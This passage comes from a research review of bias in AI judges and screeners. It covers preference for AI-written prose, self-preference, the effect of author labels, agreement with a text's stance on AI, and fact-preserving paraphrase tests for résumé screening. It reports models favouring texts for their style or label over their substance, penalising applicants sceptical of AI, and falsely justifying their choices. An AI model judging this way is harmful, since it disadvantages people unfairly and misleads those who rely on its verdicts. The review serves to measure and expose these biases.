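The papers differed in content as well as style, so the score gap can't be attributed to prose alone. Li and colleagues found that the AI papers were shorter than the human papers, with shorter sentences and paragraphs, longer words and fewer subordinate clauses. Distinct words made up 43% of the text in AI papers and 26% in human papers, though part of that difference arises because longer texts repeat more words. Several such features correlated with the review scores.

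A second test comes much closer to isolating style. Li and colleagues had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but not the content. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. That increase of 0.25 is almost as large as the original gap of 0.28 between AI and human papers. Some of it may be deserved if polishing made the arguments easier to follow, but rephrasing a paper shouldn't change its scientific merit much.

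Scores also varied with tone. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, typically because they dealt with bias, risks or attacks, tended to score lower. AI papers with more of these words scored higher, but their abstracts stayed positive in tone whatever the subject. Li and colleagues conclude that the reviewer undervalues critical work when its authors frame it negatively.

Conferences already face this situation. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), AI wrote almost all of the text in 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. In a sample of papers about language models, the AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. These averages don't show whether AI-written papers gained more than others.

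### Where a shared taste could come from

One explanation is that models favour text that is familiar to them. *Perplexity* summarises how surprising a text is to a model, based on the probability that the model gives to each fragment. For a text of N fragments,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(fragment | everything before it)),

where the sum runs over all the fragments. If a model gives every fragment a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If it gives each one a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2. Lower numbers mean more predictable text.

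Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested this idea in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), using conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a model) between the two answers, then compared the models' choices with the people's. Four of six older open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did newer models from Meta's Llama family. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the model had written one of the answers. Familiarity could explain why models favour one another's prose, if AI text is predictable to AI models in general.

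The evidence is a correlation, and predictable answers may have other merits. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the two models whose descriptions Laurito and colleagues compared with human choices. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the product results well either. Models usually find their own text the most predictable, so GPT-3.5 should have favored its own descriptions most. But all five models, including GPT-3.5, picked GPT-4's descriptions over the sellers' more often than they picked GPT-3.5's over the sellers'.

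The preference for AI-written descriptions could come from a style that preference training rewards. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, people who preferred GPT-4's answers often said they were longer, more elegant or more informative. If developers train a model on many judgments like these, it can learn to write in that style and to choose it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) offers some support, reporting that a judge's later training data and the style of the answers both influence how much it favours its own output.

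This explanation has to account for the human judges who disliked the AI's product descriptions. The models may have learned what people like in a chatbot's answer and applied it to shopping, where people like something else. Comparing one model's choices before and after preference training would be a good test. Laurito and colleagues used only models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their results can't show whether this happened.

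Fuller coverage of the facts is unlikely to be the main reason the models preferred AI texts. The preference was strongest for products, where the facts were best matched. The AI wrote those descriptions from facts in the seller's own listing, so it could not add any without inventing them, though it might have set them out more clearly. Fuller coverage is a more plausible explanation for the abstracts, because the AI writers had the whole paper to draw on.

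Deliberate salesmanship explains little of the preference, though exaggeration could have the same effect as extra facts if models take sales talk more literally than people do. In the 2024 draft, Laurito and colleagues report that GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 88% of the time when the writing prompt asked for an attractive description and 87% when it didn't.

### Tests on newer models

All five models in the published experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026. The percentages for GPT-4's descriptions therefore aren't estimates for today's assistants, whose preference may be weaker, stronger or different.

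Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI judges still favour AI-written text. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an automated judge, a Qwen model, gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. An Elo lead of 400 points predicts about ten wins for every loss, so a lead of 2,180 means that the judge almost always preferred GPT-5.2's drafts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model scored stories without knowing who wrote them. Its scores differed from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity and strongly favoured AI stories. But both studies concern the quality of texts that differed in content, so they don't show how a model would choose between two products with the same features.

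In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested a setting closer to a real purchase. They showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a mock shop page with eight products and their prices, ratings and review counts. An AI then rewrote one product's description to appeal to the AI buyer, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of model and product category, but it reached 23.6 points in one combination.

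By comparison, an average rating 0.1 stars higher would raise a product's share from 10% to between 15% and 20%. Wording seems to matter less when a buyer can also see prices and ratings, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. The AI that rewrote the descriptions had data on how well each rival had sold and could choose which features to stress, so its gains don't come from style alone. Allouah and colleagues had no human shoppers for comparison, so some of the new descriptions may have been better for people too.

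## Self-preference, author labels and agreement

A model that picks an AI-written description may favour AI prose in general, or the choice may have a narrower cause. The model may give extra preference to its own text, which is called *self-preference*, or to text from a related model, such as an older one by the same developer. It may also be responding to a label that names the author, or to an opinion in the text that it tends to reward. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one factor at a time.

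| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model's text | The judge | The texts | The model that wrote a text picks it more often than other models do |
| Related model's text | The judge, leaving out the writer | The texts | Models related to the writer pick its text more often than unrelated models do |
| Stated author | The label | The texts and the judge | Choices follow the label |
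| Agreement | The opinion in the text | The facts, the style and the judge | Choices follow the opinion |

Comparing several judges on the same texts also helps to rule out quality as an explanation for a judge's preference, since all of them should prefer a better text.

### A model's own summaries against people's

The best-known claim of self-preference in hiring comes from Xu and colleagues. They started with 2,245 résumés that jobseekers from 24 occupations had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed each résumé's executive summary, a short paragraph introducing the applicant, and had nine models each write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

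Their simpler measure of bias is a difference between two selection rates:

bias = P(chosen | own text) − P(chosen | other text).

Every comparison has exactly one winner, so a model that picks its own text with probability p picks the other with probability 1 − p. Its bias is the difference between the two, 2p − 1. A bias of 67% therefore means that the model picks its own text 83.5% of the time, about five times as often as the other text. Eight of the nine models had a positive bias, from 26% to 98%, so they chose their own summaries between 63% and 99% of the time.

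A model could get such a result by writing better summaries. The second measure takes quality into account:

bias = P(own chosen | own is better) − P(other chosen | other is better).

Suppose a model picks its own summary in 95% of the pairs where that summary is better, but picks the applicant's summary in only 40% of the pairs where the applicant's is better. Its bias is the difference between the two rates, 55 points. A judge that always picked the better summary would score zero.

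Xu and colleagues estimated this second bias with a regression that adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The five larger models still had biases of 67% (GPT-4-turbo) to 82% (GPT-4o), which correspond to picking their own text 83.5% to 91% of the time when the two summaries match on those features. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had no such bias. They also estimated it by having 18 people each judge 30 pairs without knowing who had written each summary. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even when these people preferred the applicant's.

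Neither method fully solves the problem. Tone and word choice are part of style, so adjusting for them removes some of what the experiment is meant to measure. The regression also has no variable for whether a summary mentions a degree. The human judges could open the full résumé, but the models saw only the two summaries.

The models could pick out the most impressive facts from the rest of the résumé, while applicants often wrote about their goals instead. A quarter of the applicants' summaries had 32 words or fewer, and the shortest had three. Xu and colleagues describe the screener's task as judging the "overall presentation of skills and experience", but they prompted it to pick the stronger candidate, so it should prefer a summary that lists a relevant degree to one that doesn't. Some of the 67% to 82% may therefore reflect sound judgement of substance.

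A robustness check in the paper's appendix comes closer to comparing summaries of equal substance, because it used light revisions of the applicants' own summaries, such as the customer-service one, instead of new ones. The biases below, calculated from the published regression coefficients, are smaller but still large.

| Model | Bias with a new summary | Bias with a light revision | Own text chosen after a light revision |
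|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% | 82% |

For GPT-4o and Qwen, about 40% of the bias disappeared, perhaps because the new summaries had better facts or because they moved further from the applicant's style. The check doesn't guarantee that the facts stay the same either. In the customer-service summary, DeepSeek changed an applicant who wanted to "contribute to company success" into one who would "drive organizational success". But most of these revisions had little room for new qualifications, so the remaining bias is better evidence than the main figures that wording has an effect.

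To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting. In each run, a model chose four of ten summaries: five written by applicants and the model's versions of those five. They ran this 30 times for each occupation with each of three models. On average, the AI versions were "23% to 60% more likely" to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as agriculture.

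The paper gives no formula for these percentages, and they aren't odds. An even split would give the AI versions two of the four places. If 60% is a ratio of selection rates, they got about 2.5 in the most affected occupation. If it is a difference in selection rates, as in the simpler bias measure, they got about 3.5. The simulation also used the newly written summaries, so it has the same problem of unequal facts, and it included no applicants who were clearly better qualified than their AI-using rivals.

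### Own model or any model

Each model in this experiment compared a person's summary only with its own summary. GPT-4o never chose between a person's summary and DeepSeek's, so its 82% could reflect a preference for its own text or for AI text in general. The experiment by Laurito and colleagues can distinguish the two, because each of its five models judged descriptions written by all five.

Żatuchin re-analysed those results with a model that splits each preference into parts:

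share(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ × [i = j] + error.

Here share(i, j) is how often judge j picked writer i's text over the human one, and μ is the overall average. The term a(i) measures how much writer i's text appeals to all judges, and b(j) measures how strongly judge j favours AI text in general. The bracket equals 1 when the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference a model gives its own writing. In a complete grid like this one, γ equals the average for models judging their own text minus the average for all other combinations. For products, these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so γ was 1.3 percentage points.

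The premium was −1.0 points for papers, 5.4 for films and 1.9 for all three combined. To see how easily chance could produce 1.9, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "self" in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen arrangements gave a premium at least as large, so p = 0.14. The 95% interval for the combined premium is −0.8 to 4.6 points.

A result like this is informative only if the test could have found a real effect. In simulations, the combined test detected a true 5-point premium 97% of the time and a true 3.4-point premium 80% of the time. The data therefore make a large own-model premium unlikely for these five models, but they don't rule out one of two or three points. The film results are the least certain, because on their own they would have revealed a 5-point premium only 42% of the time.

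Results for a given writer and judge varied far more than random sampling predicts. In three runs with the same prompts, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Treating each of the 21,828 choices as independent would have ignored this variation and made the combined premium look highly significant. Repeating the same comparison more often does little to reduce the variation, so future studies would gain more from adding models. Żatuchin estimates that a test with eight models and 200 choices per combination would have about as much statistical power as one with five models and 3,000 choices per combination.

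Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. Such a company has an interest in whether one text can appeal to every AI system or each system needs its own. The counts come from the original researchers' public repository, so others can check the analysis.

The re-analysis is consistent with the biases of 67% to 82% in hiring. When a model compares its own text with a person's, the measured bias includes both its preference for AI text in general and any extra preference for its own. Bias is 2p − 1, where p is how often the model picks a text, so an extra preference of 1.9 points in p adds only 3.8 points to the bias. The top of the interval, 4.6 points, adds about 9. If résumés are like products, papers and films in this respect, most of the hiring bias comes from a general preference for AI text, which models share.

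The résumé experiment supports this. Xu and colleagues also had three models choose between their own summaries and one another's. The regression coefficients for the light revisions imply the following rates.

| Text | Rival text | Writer's own model picked it | Rival's model picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's | GPT-4o's | 62% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B's | GPT-4o's | 67% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3's | Llama-3.3-70B's | 54% | 47% |

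GPT-4o usually picked each rival's revisions over its own. A model picked its own text only one to seven percentage points more often than the rival model picked that same text, so the two judges largely agreed on which text was better.

The unadjusted results of the main experiment are less clear. DeepSeek picked its own new summaries over Llama's 84.5% of the time, while Llama picked DeepSeek's 53% of the time. This could be self-preference by DeepSeek, but Llama also picked its own summaries over GPT-4o's close to 50% of the time, so it may have had only weak preferences between AI texts.

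If models mostly favoured their own writing, applicants would gain by guessing which model the employer uses, and employers could reduce the problem by screening with an unusual one. If models instead share a taste, almost any capable writing model helps an applicant, and switching the screening model changes little.

The evidence on related models is mixed. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked each other's text slightly less often than the rest of the statistical model predicts, but one pair of related models is too few to draw a conclusion. Two studies that Żatuchin cites did find family effects. Awuni and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, excluded each model's scores for its own output and still found that models favoured related models by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with physicians on clinical answers and found advantages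 of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Google's Gemma family. Those judges were assessing answers, and related models may also make the same mistakes, so the effects may not apply to descriptions of products or people.

### Corrections to earlier claims of self-preference

Much of the interest in self-preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They tested three models on news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Xu and colleagues suggest that self-recognition is a likely cause of the bias in hiring. But they didn't test whether their models recognised their own résumé summaries, and two studies that Żatuchin cites found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

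A model may also favour its own answer because the answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues examined this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, programming and knowledge questions with checkable answers. According to Żatuchin's summary, most of the self-preference of strong judges was warranted. Self-preference is harmful when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

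Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably found it hard, and may do little better than guess when comparing two answers to it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being better than correct ones, and gave other models' wrong answers about 43%. So only about 19 of the 62 percentage points depended on whose answer it was.

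Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the rerun of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to favour their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones, though another AI, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. For example, Llama-3.3-70B kept a 23-point preference for its own wrong answers on MMLU.

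Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of equal quality. Two AI judges scored 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. The researchers showed each model pairs of equal answers in both orders. They measured how often it picked its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

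Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral, so these results don't fit a general rule that models favour themselves. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, which picked its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which picked its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

The individual figures are harder to interpret. The baseline is an average over other models' answers, so it doesn't account for how popular one model's style is. If every judge liked LongCat's style, LongCat would appear to favour itself even if authorship had no effect. The a(i) term in Żatuchin's model is meant to remove this effect. Some of the 17 apparent biases could therefore come from liking or disliking a style that the model happens to write in.

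In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models, most of them from 2026, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them.

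Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage for a model's own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to zero without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything similar scores. Dropping judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, but an analysis that kept all ten and let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference. So judges did not give selections higher scores just because they had made the same kind of choices themselves.

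### What a stated author changes

A label can shift a judgement even when the text stays the same. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not significant.

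All ten models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them when the work was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. In a follow-up on research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility. A label can evidently change how a model rates a text's particular qualities, as well as its overall opinion.

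Telling a model that a person wrote the text has a larger effect. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them, and 556 people and 13 models chose which version matched each style better. Some judges saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

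| Labels | People chose GPT-4's text | Models chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Moving the "human" label from Queneau's text to GPT-4's raised the share of judgments favoring GPT-4's text by 13.7 points among people and 34.3 points among models. The effect was larger in each of the 13 models than in people. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the models, so the result didn't depend on Queneau's fame. When 14 models judged texts written by all 14, the effect was 25.8 points.

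The models' explanations changed too. One of the styles forbids the letter *e*. The published English version follows this rule, but GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% of the time when the label credited a person, and some claimed that it had avoided the letter. People were less likely to choose it under the false label.

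This bias is the opposite of the one in the product experiment, where models favoured unlabelled AI prose. Without labels, the models in the Queneau experiment showed no preference for GPT-4's text and chose it less often than people did. That may be because the competing text was by a celebrated author and expertly translated, or because matching a literary style is unlike choosing a product. Either way, a model can favour AI-sounding prose and still mark down a text labelled as AI-written.

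Suppose a job site asks applicants whether they used AI. If a screener responds to labels as these models did, an applicant who answers honestly may do worse than one who used the same tool and didn't disclose it. Hiding the label would remove that penalty but not the effect of style. An assistant that passes a test with unlabelled texts could still fail one with labels, so a check for provenance neutrality needs both tests.

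The effect of a label can also depend on the role a model plays. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, had GPT-4o simulate company boards voting on 77 business proposals, each labelled once as AI-generated and once as human-authored. Boards whose members were told to trust AI approved both versions equally often, while boards of AI sceptics approved the AI-labelled versions 9.1 points less often than the human-labelled ones.

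### Agreement with what a text says

Self-preference and agreement are easy to confuse because a model often agrees with what its own text says. Żatuchin gives an example from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan and colleagues, 2024), in which four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. The premium for a model's own passage was 14.8 points, far above the 1.9 points for descriptions. But a model that writes a passage to answer a question puts its own beliefs into it, so it may later rely on that passage because it agrees with the answer, regardless of who wrote it.

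To isolate the effect of agreement, an experimenter has to change what a text says while keeping its style and author fixed. Mao and colleagues came close to this with 566 real résumés. A language model rewrote each applicant's introduction in four versions with the same qualifications and a similar length and tone. The first expressed trust in AI and support for automation. The second was sceptical of AI and stressed verification and human oversight, without being hostile. The third mentioned practical use of AI but took no clear position. The fourth left AI out and stressed communication and reliability. Because a model wrote all four, a general preference for AI-written prose couldn't explain why one version was favoured over another.

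Seven models compared the versions in both orders. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a score of 60 means 80% wins and 20% losses if there are no ties.

| Comparison | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting over neutral | −34 | +37 |
| Trusting over no mention of AI | +17 | +81 |
| Neutral over no mention of AI | +9 | +81 |
| Trusting over sceptical | +42 | +81 |
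| Neutral over sceptical | +16 | +81 |
| No mention of AI over sceptical | +6 | +62 |

All seven models ranked the sceptical version last. The evidence that they reward trust itself is much weaker, because Gemini 3 Flash clearly favoured the neutral version over the trusting one and two other models showed almost no preference between them. Mentioning AI helped with every model, even for jobs such as chef and fitness instructor, where Mao and colleagues considered AI skills only weakly relevant.

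Calling this "agreement" goes a little beyond the evidence, because the experiment didn't measure the screeners' own views on AI. The models often described the applicants they preferred as more efficient or strategic, so they may have taken caution as a sign of slow work. A stricter test would first ask each model for its opinions on several issues, including some unrelated to work, and then see whether applicants who share its opinions do better.

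This case is hard because an attitude to AI is part of a text's content, so a rewrite that keeps the facts fixed would have to preserve it. A screener could be neutral about style and authorship and still reject every applicant who is sceptical of AI. Whether that is a mistake depends on the job. A hospital hiring someone to check automated diagnoses may want the applicant who insists on verification, while a marketing team may want the one who automates everything. For a chef's job, either attitude is weak evidence of cooking ability. The principal has to decide whether the attitude counts as substance, because the assistant can't settle that by ignoring how the text is written.

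In a further test with different applicants competing for the same kind of job, attitude had a limited effect compared with real differences in qualifications. But a consistent penalty could still shape who gets hired. In boardrooms simulated by Mao and colleagues, AI-trusting boards approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw and sceptical boards approved 14.9%, while both approved 97.5% of the sound ones. The board members were models playing roles, and real sceptics may behave differently. If they are at all similar, a company that lets such a screener choose its managers could end up with fewer people who would catch its mistakes.

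## Testing with paraphrases that keep the facts fixed

Some of the model-written summaries in Xu and colleagues' study mentioned a degree or a language that the applicant had left out, so a screener could have preferred them for good reasons. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by starting from a list of facts instead of an existing text. They turn the list into several texts that differ only in style, then check whether the assistant's decisions change. A *counterfactual paraphrase* is a rewrite that changes a text's style or apparent origin but keeps its facts.

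The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a record of facts for each option, such as an applicant's skills, experience and results, and make some options better than others.
2. Render each record in several styles, such as bullet points, paragraphs and AI-polished prose.
3. Reject any rendering that adds, loses or changes a fact.
4. Have the assistant score the remaining texts, or choose between them, with the same instructions every time.
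5. Compare the decisions. The assistant should pick the better option where there is one, and its decision should stay the same where only the style has changed.

Chen and Xiao (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They took 17 occupations from O*NET, an American database of jobs and the skills they require. For each occupation they invented six applicants, two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They turned each of the 102 profiles into five résumés: the original in bullet points, a wordier version that repeated the same facts, a version in paragraphs, an AI-polished version, and one with the jumbled lines that software can produce when it extracts text from a file.

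Each prompt contained one résumé, which the model scored against the requirements of the job. Chen and Xiao compared the scores afterwards, so the order of the applicants couldn't affect the result.

### Checking that the facts survive

A program checked all 510 résumés before any model scored them. It rejected any that lacked a required fact, claimed a relevant skill that wasn't in the profile, or revealed the applicant's level. It accepted 505. A check like this is consistent and takes little compute, but the published rules wouldn't catch a change from "helped with" to "led".

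People can catch such changes if they have a clear rule. Annotators for *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) rejected a rewritten scientific claim if it added, removed or changed a detail, such as a number or the direction of a comparison. They accepted changes in tone, word choice and emphasis. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) applied a stricter rule to rewordings of the safety policies that AI judges use to decide whether another AI complied. Three annotators compared each rewording with the original on six points, including scope and exceptions, and all three had to agree that none had changed. At the first attempt, 97% of the rewordings passed. Annotators could check reworded résumés in a similar way, comparing skills, dates, level of responsibility and size of results separately.

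The label that marks one option as better needs checking too. Castleman and colleagues used language models to add qualifications to résumés or remove them, then reviewed 80 of the resulting pairs by hand and discarded four with minor errors. The unreviewed pairs probably contain some errors too. In one of their published examples, seven of eight models declined to choose between an applicant with a computer science degree and one with no education listed, and the researchers counted this as a mistake. But the job required a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the second applicant might also have qualified.

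### Why stability alone is not enough

A screener that always answers "A" would pass any stability test, so each such test needs a second one in which the facts change.

Weng and colleagues gave their safety judges reworded versions of a policy, along with a strict and a lenient version of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did well on both tests. Rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than repeating the same question did. Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed the verdict in 59% of cases, always from "unsafe" to "safe".

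Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), did much worse at detecting real changes. In each of 493 tests, a model wrote one answer that met a given criterion and one that broke it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged them separately. Its verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of the tests, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in the other 44.4%. If such a judge also kept its verdict when only the style changed, that would be weak evidence that it ignored style.

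*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing AI judges, includes rewrites that reverse the meaning, which should change the judgement. It also includes rewrites that alter only layout, wording or length, which should leave the judgement unchanged.

Castleman and colleagues measure their two conditions for a valid screener separately, as *criterion validity* on unequal pairs and *discriminant validity* on equal ones:

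criterion validity = (1 / number of unequal pairs) × Σ [picks the better applicant]

discriminant validity = (1 / number of equal pairs) × Σ [abstains]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The researchers started with real job descriptions and generated a base résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. To create unequal pairs, they removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. To create equal pairs, they reworded the base résumé and gave the copies names, awards or memberships associated with different races and genders. They built 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones.

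The results below are for software engineering jobs. The last two columns come from a smaller test in which the researchers edited real résumés posted on Reddit.

| Model | Picked the better applicant | Abstained on equal pairs | Picked the better applicant (real résumés) | Abstained on equal pairs (real résumés) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% | 81% | 66% |
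| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 87% | 92% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 90% | 83% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 75% | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 72% | 70% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% | 66% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% | 43% | 98% |

Judging a model requires scores on both equal and unequal pairs. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of the equal pairs, better than Claude Sonnet 4, but largely because it abstains a lot. Across all the jobs, 94% of its errors on unequal pairs were abstentions. Gemma 3 12B nearly always found the better applicant when there was one, but it also picked a winner in most of the equal pairs.

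A change in the instructions can move a model from one problem to the other. Rewording the prompt, with no intended change to the task, raised Gemma's abstentions on equal pairs from 37% to 89% and lowered its success on unequal pairs from 96% to 69%. An audit that reported only the equal pairs would have shown a large improvement and missed the drop on unequal pairs.

Small differences were harder to detect than large ones. When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant in 87% of the pairs Claude had generated and 93% of the pairs Gemini had generated. When they differed by three, it reached 99% on both sets. GPT-4o-mini went from 50% to 86% on Claude's pairs and from 59% to 97% on Gemini's. A test that uses only large differences will therefore overstate how well a screener handles closely matched applicants.

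Where a fact appeared in the résumé also seemed to matter. Models identified the better applicant about 83% of the time when the extra qualification appeared in the body, but only 66% when it appeared only in the opening summary. There were just 28 such cases, and nearly all involved "soft" skills such as curiosity, which were harder for models to detect anyway.

These results can't isolate the effect of style, because the equal pairs differed in both wording and demographic signals, and either could have caused a model's choice. The models' explanations don't reliably show which one did, since some cited the winner's "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting.

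### Chen and Xiao's results

Chen and Xiao varied only the presentation. They used *validity* for the share of pairs with a known better applicant in which that applicant gets the higher score:

validity = (1/N) × Σ [score of the stronger applicant > score of the weaker]

They compared decisions before and after a change of style. The decision on applicants i and j is the sign of the difference between their scores:

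D(i, j) = sign(score i − score j)

It is +1 if i is ahead, −1 if j is ahead and 0 if they tie. The *flip rate* is the share of decisions that change when both résumés appear in a new style:

flip rate = (1/M) × Σ [D in the new style ≠ D in the original style]

There were 1,000 such comparisons for each model. The best-performing model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the stronger applicant higher 78.1% of the time, but 29.6% of its decisions flipped.

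| Screener | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.551 | 28.5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.488 | 4.0% |

BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the search terms it contains, was by far the most stable screener in the table and the worst at finding the stronger applicant. It was stable partly because the rewrites kept many of the key phrases from the job requirements. Rewrites with more synonyms would probably have changed its results more.

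Chen and Xiao also report how often each style flipped Qwen2.5-7B's decisions: 47.2% for jumbled layout, 40.4% for AI polish, 38.0% for paragraphs and 25.2% for extra words. They treat these figures as an illustration, since Qwen's validity wasn't reliably better than keyword search's. Still, the figures suggest that a test using only AI polish would miss much of the instability.

A flip can turn a right decision into a wrong one or correct a mistake, so the number of flips doesn't show whether decisions got better or worse. The count also includes changes that an employer might not care about. Six applicants form 15 pairs, and in three of those pairs both applicants are at the same level. If two such applicants tie in one style and differ by a single point in another, that counts as a flip.

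Same-level pairs can't explain the whole result, because they make up only about 200 of the 1,000 comparisons. Even if every one of them had flipped, about 96 of Llama-3.1-8B's 296 flips would remain, which is 12% of the decisions between applicants at different levels.

But in most of the flips, a tie probably appeared or disappeared, rather than one applicant overtaking the other. Chen and Xiao also report Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It equals 1 for identical rankings, and without ties it is 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in reversed order). If all the flips, 29.6% of pairs, had put the other applicant ahead, τ would be about 0.41. The reported average for Llama-3.1-8B is much higher, at 0.755.

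The validity formula also penalizes ties, because it counts a tie between a strong and a weak applicant as a failure. This may help explain the results when Chen and Xiao changed the prompt format. Chat models work best with a template that their developers used in training. With this template, Gemma-2-2B's validity doubled from 0.287 to 0.576, but its flip rate rose from 36.3% to 45.6%. If the template led the model to give fewer tied scores, it would have had more chances both to be right and to flip.

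The test also misses a bias that matters for AI-written text, because it changes both applicants' style together. If a screener adds ten points to every polished résumé, both applicants gain ten points, so the difference between them stays the same and the flip rate is zero. Yet the same screener would strongly favour a polished applicant over a plain one. To detect this, a test has to polish one applicant's text and leave the other's alone, then do the reverse.

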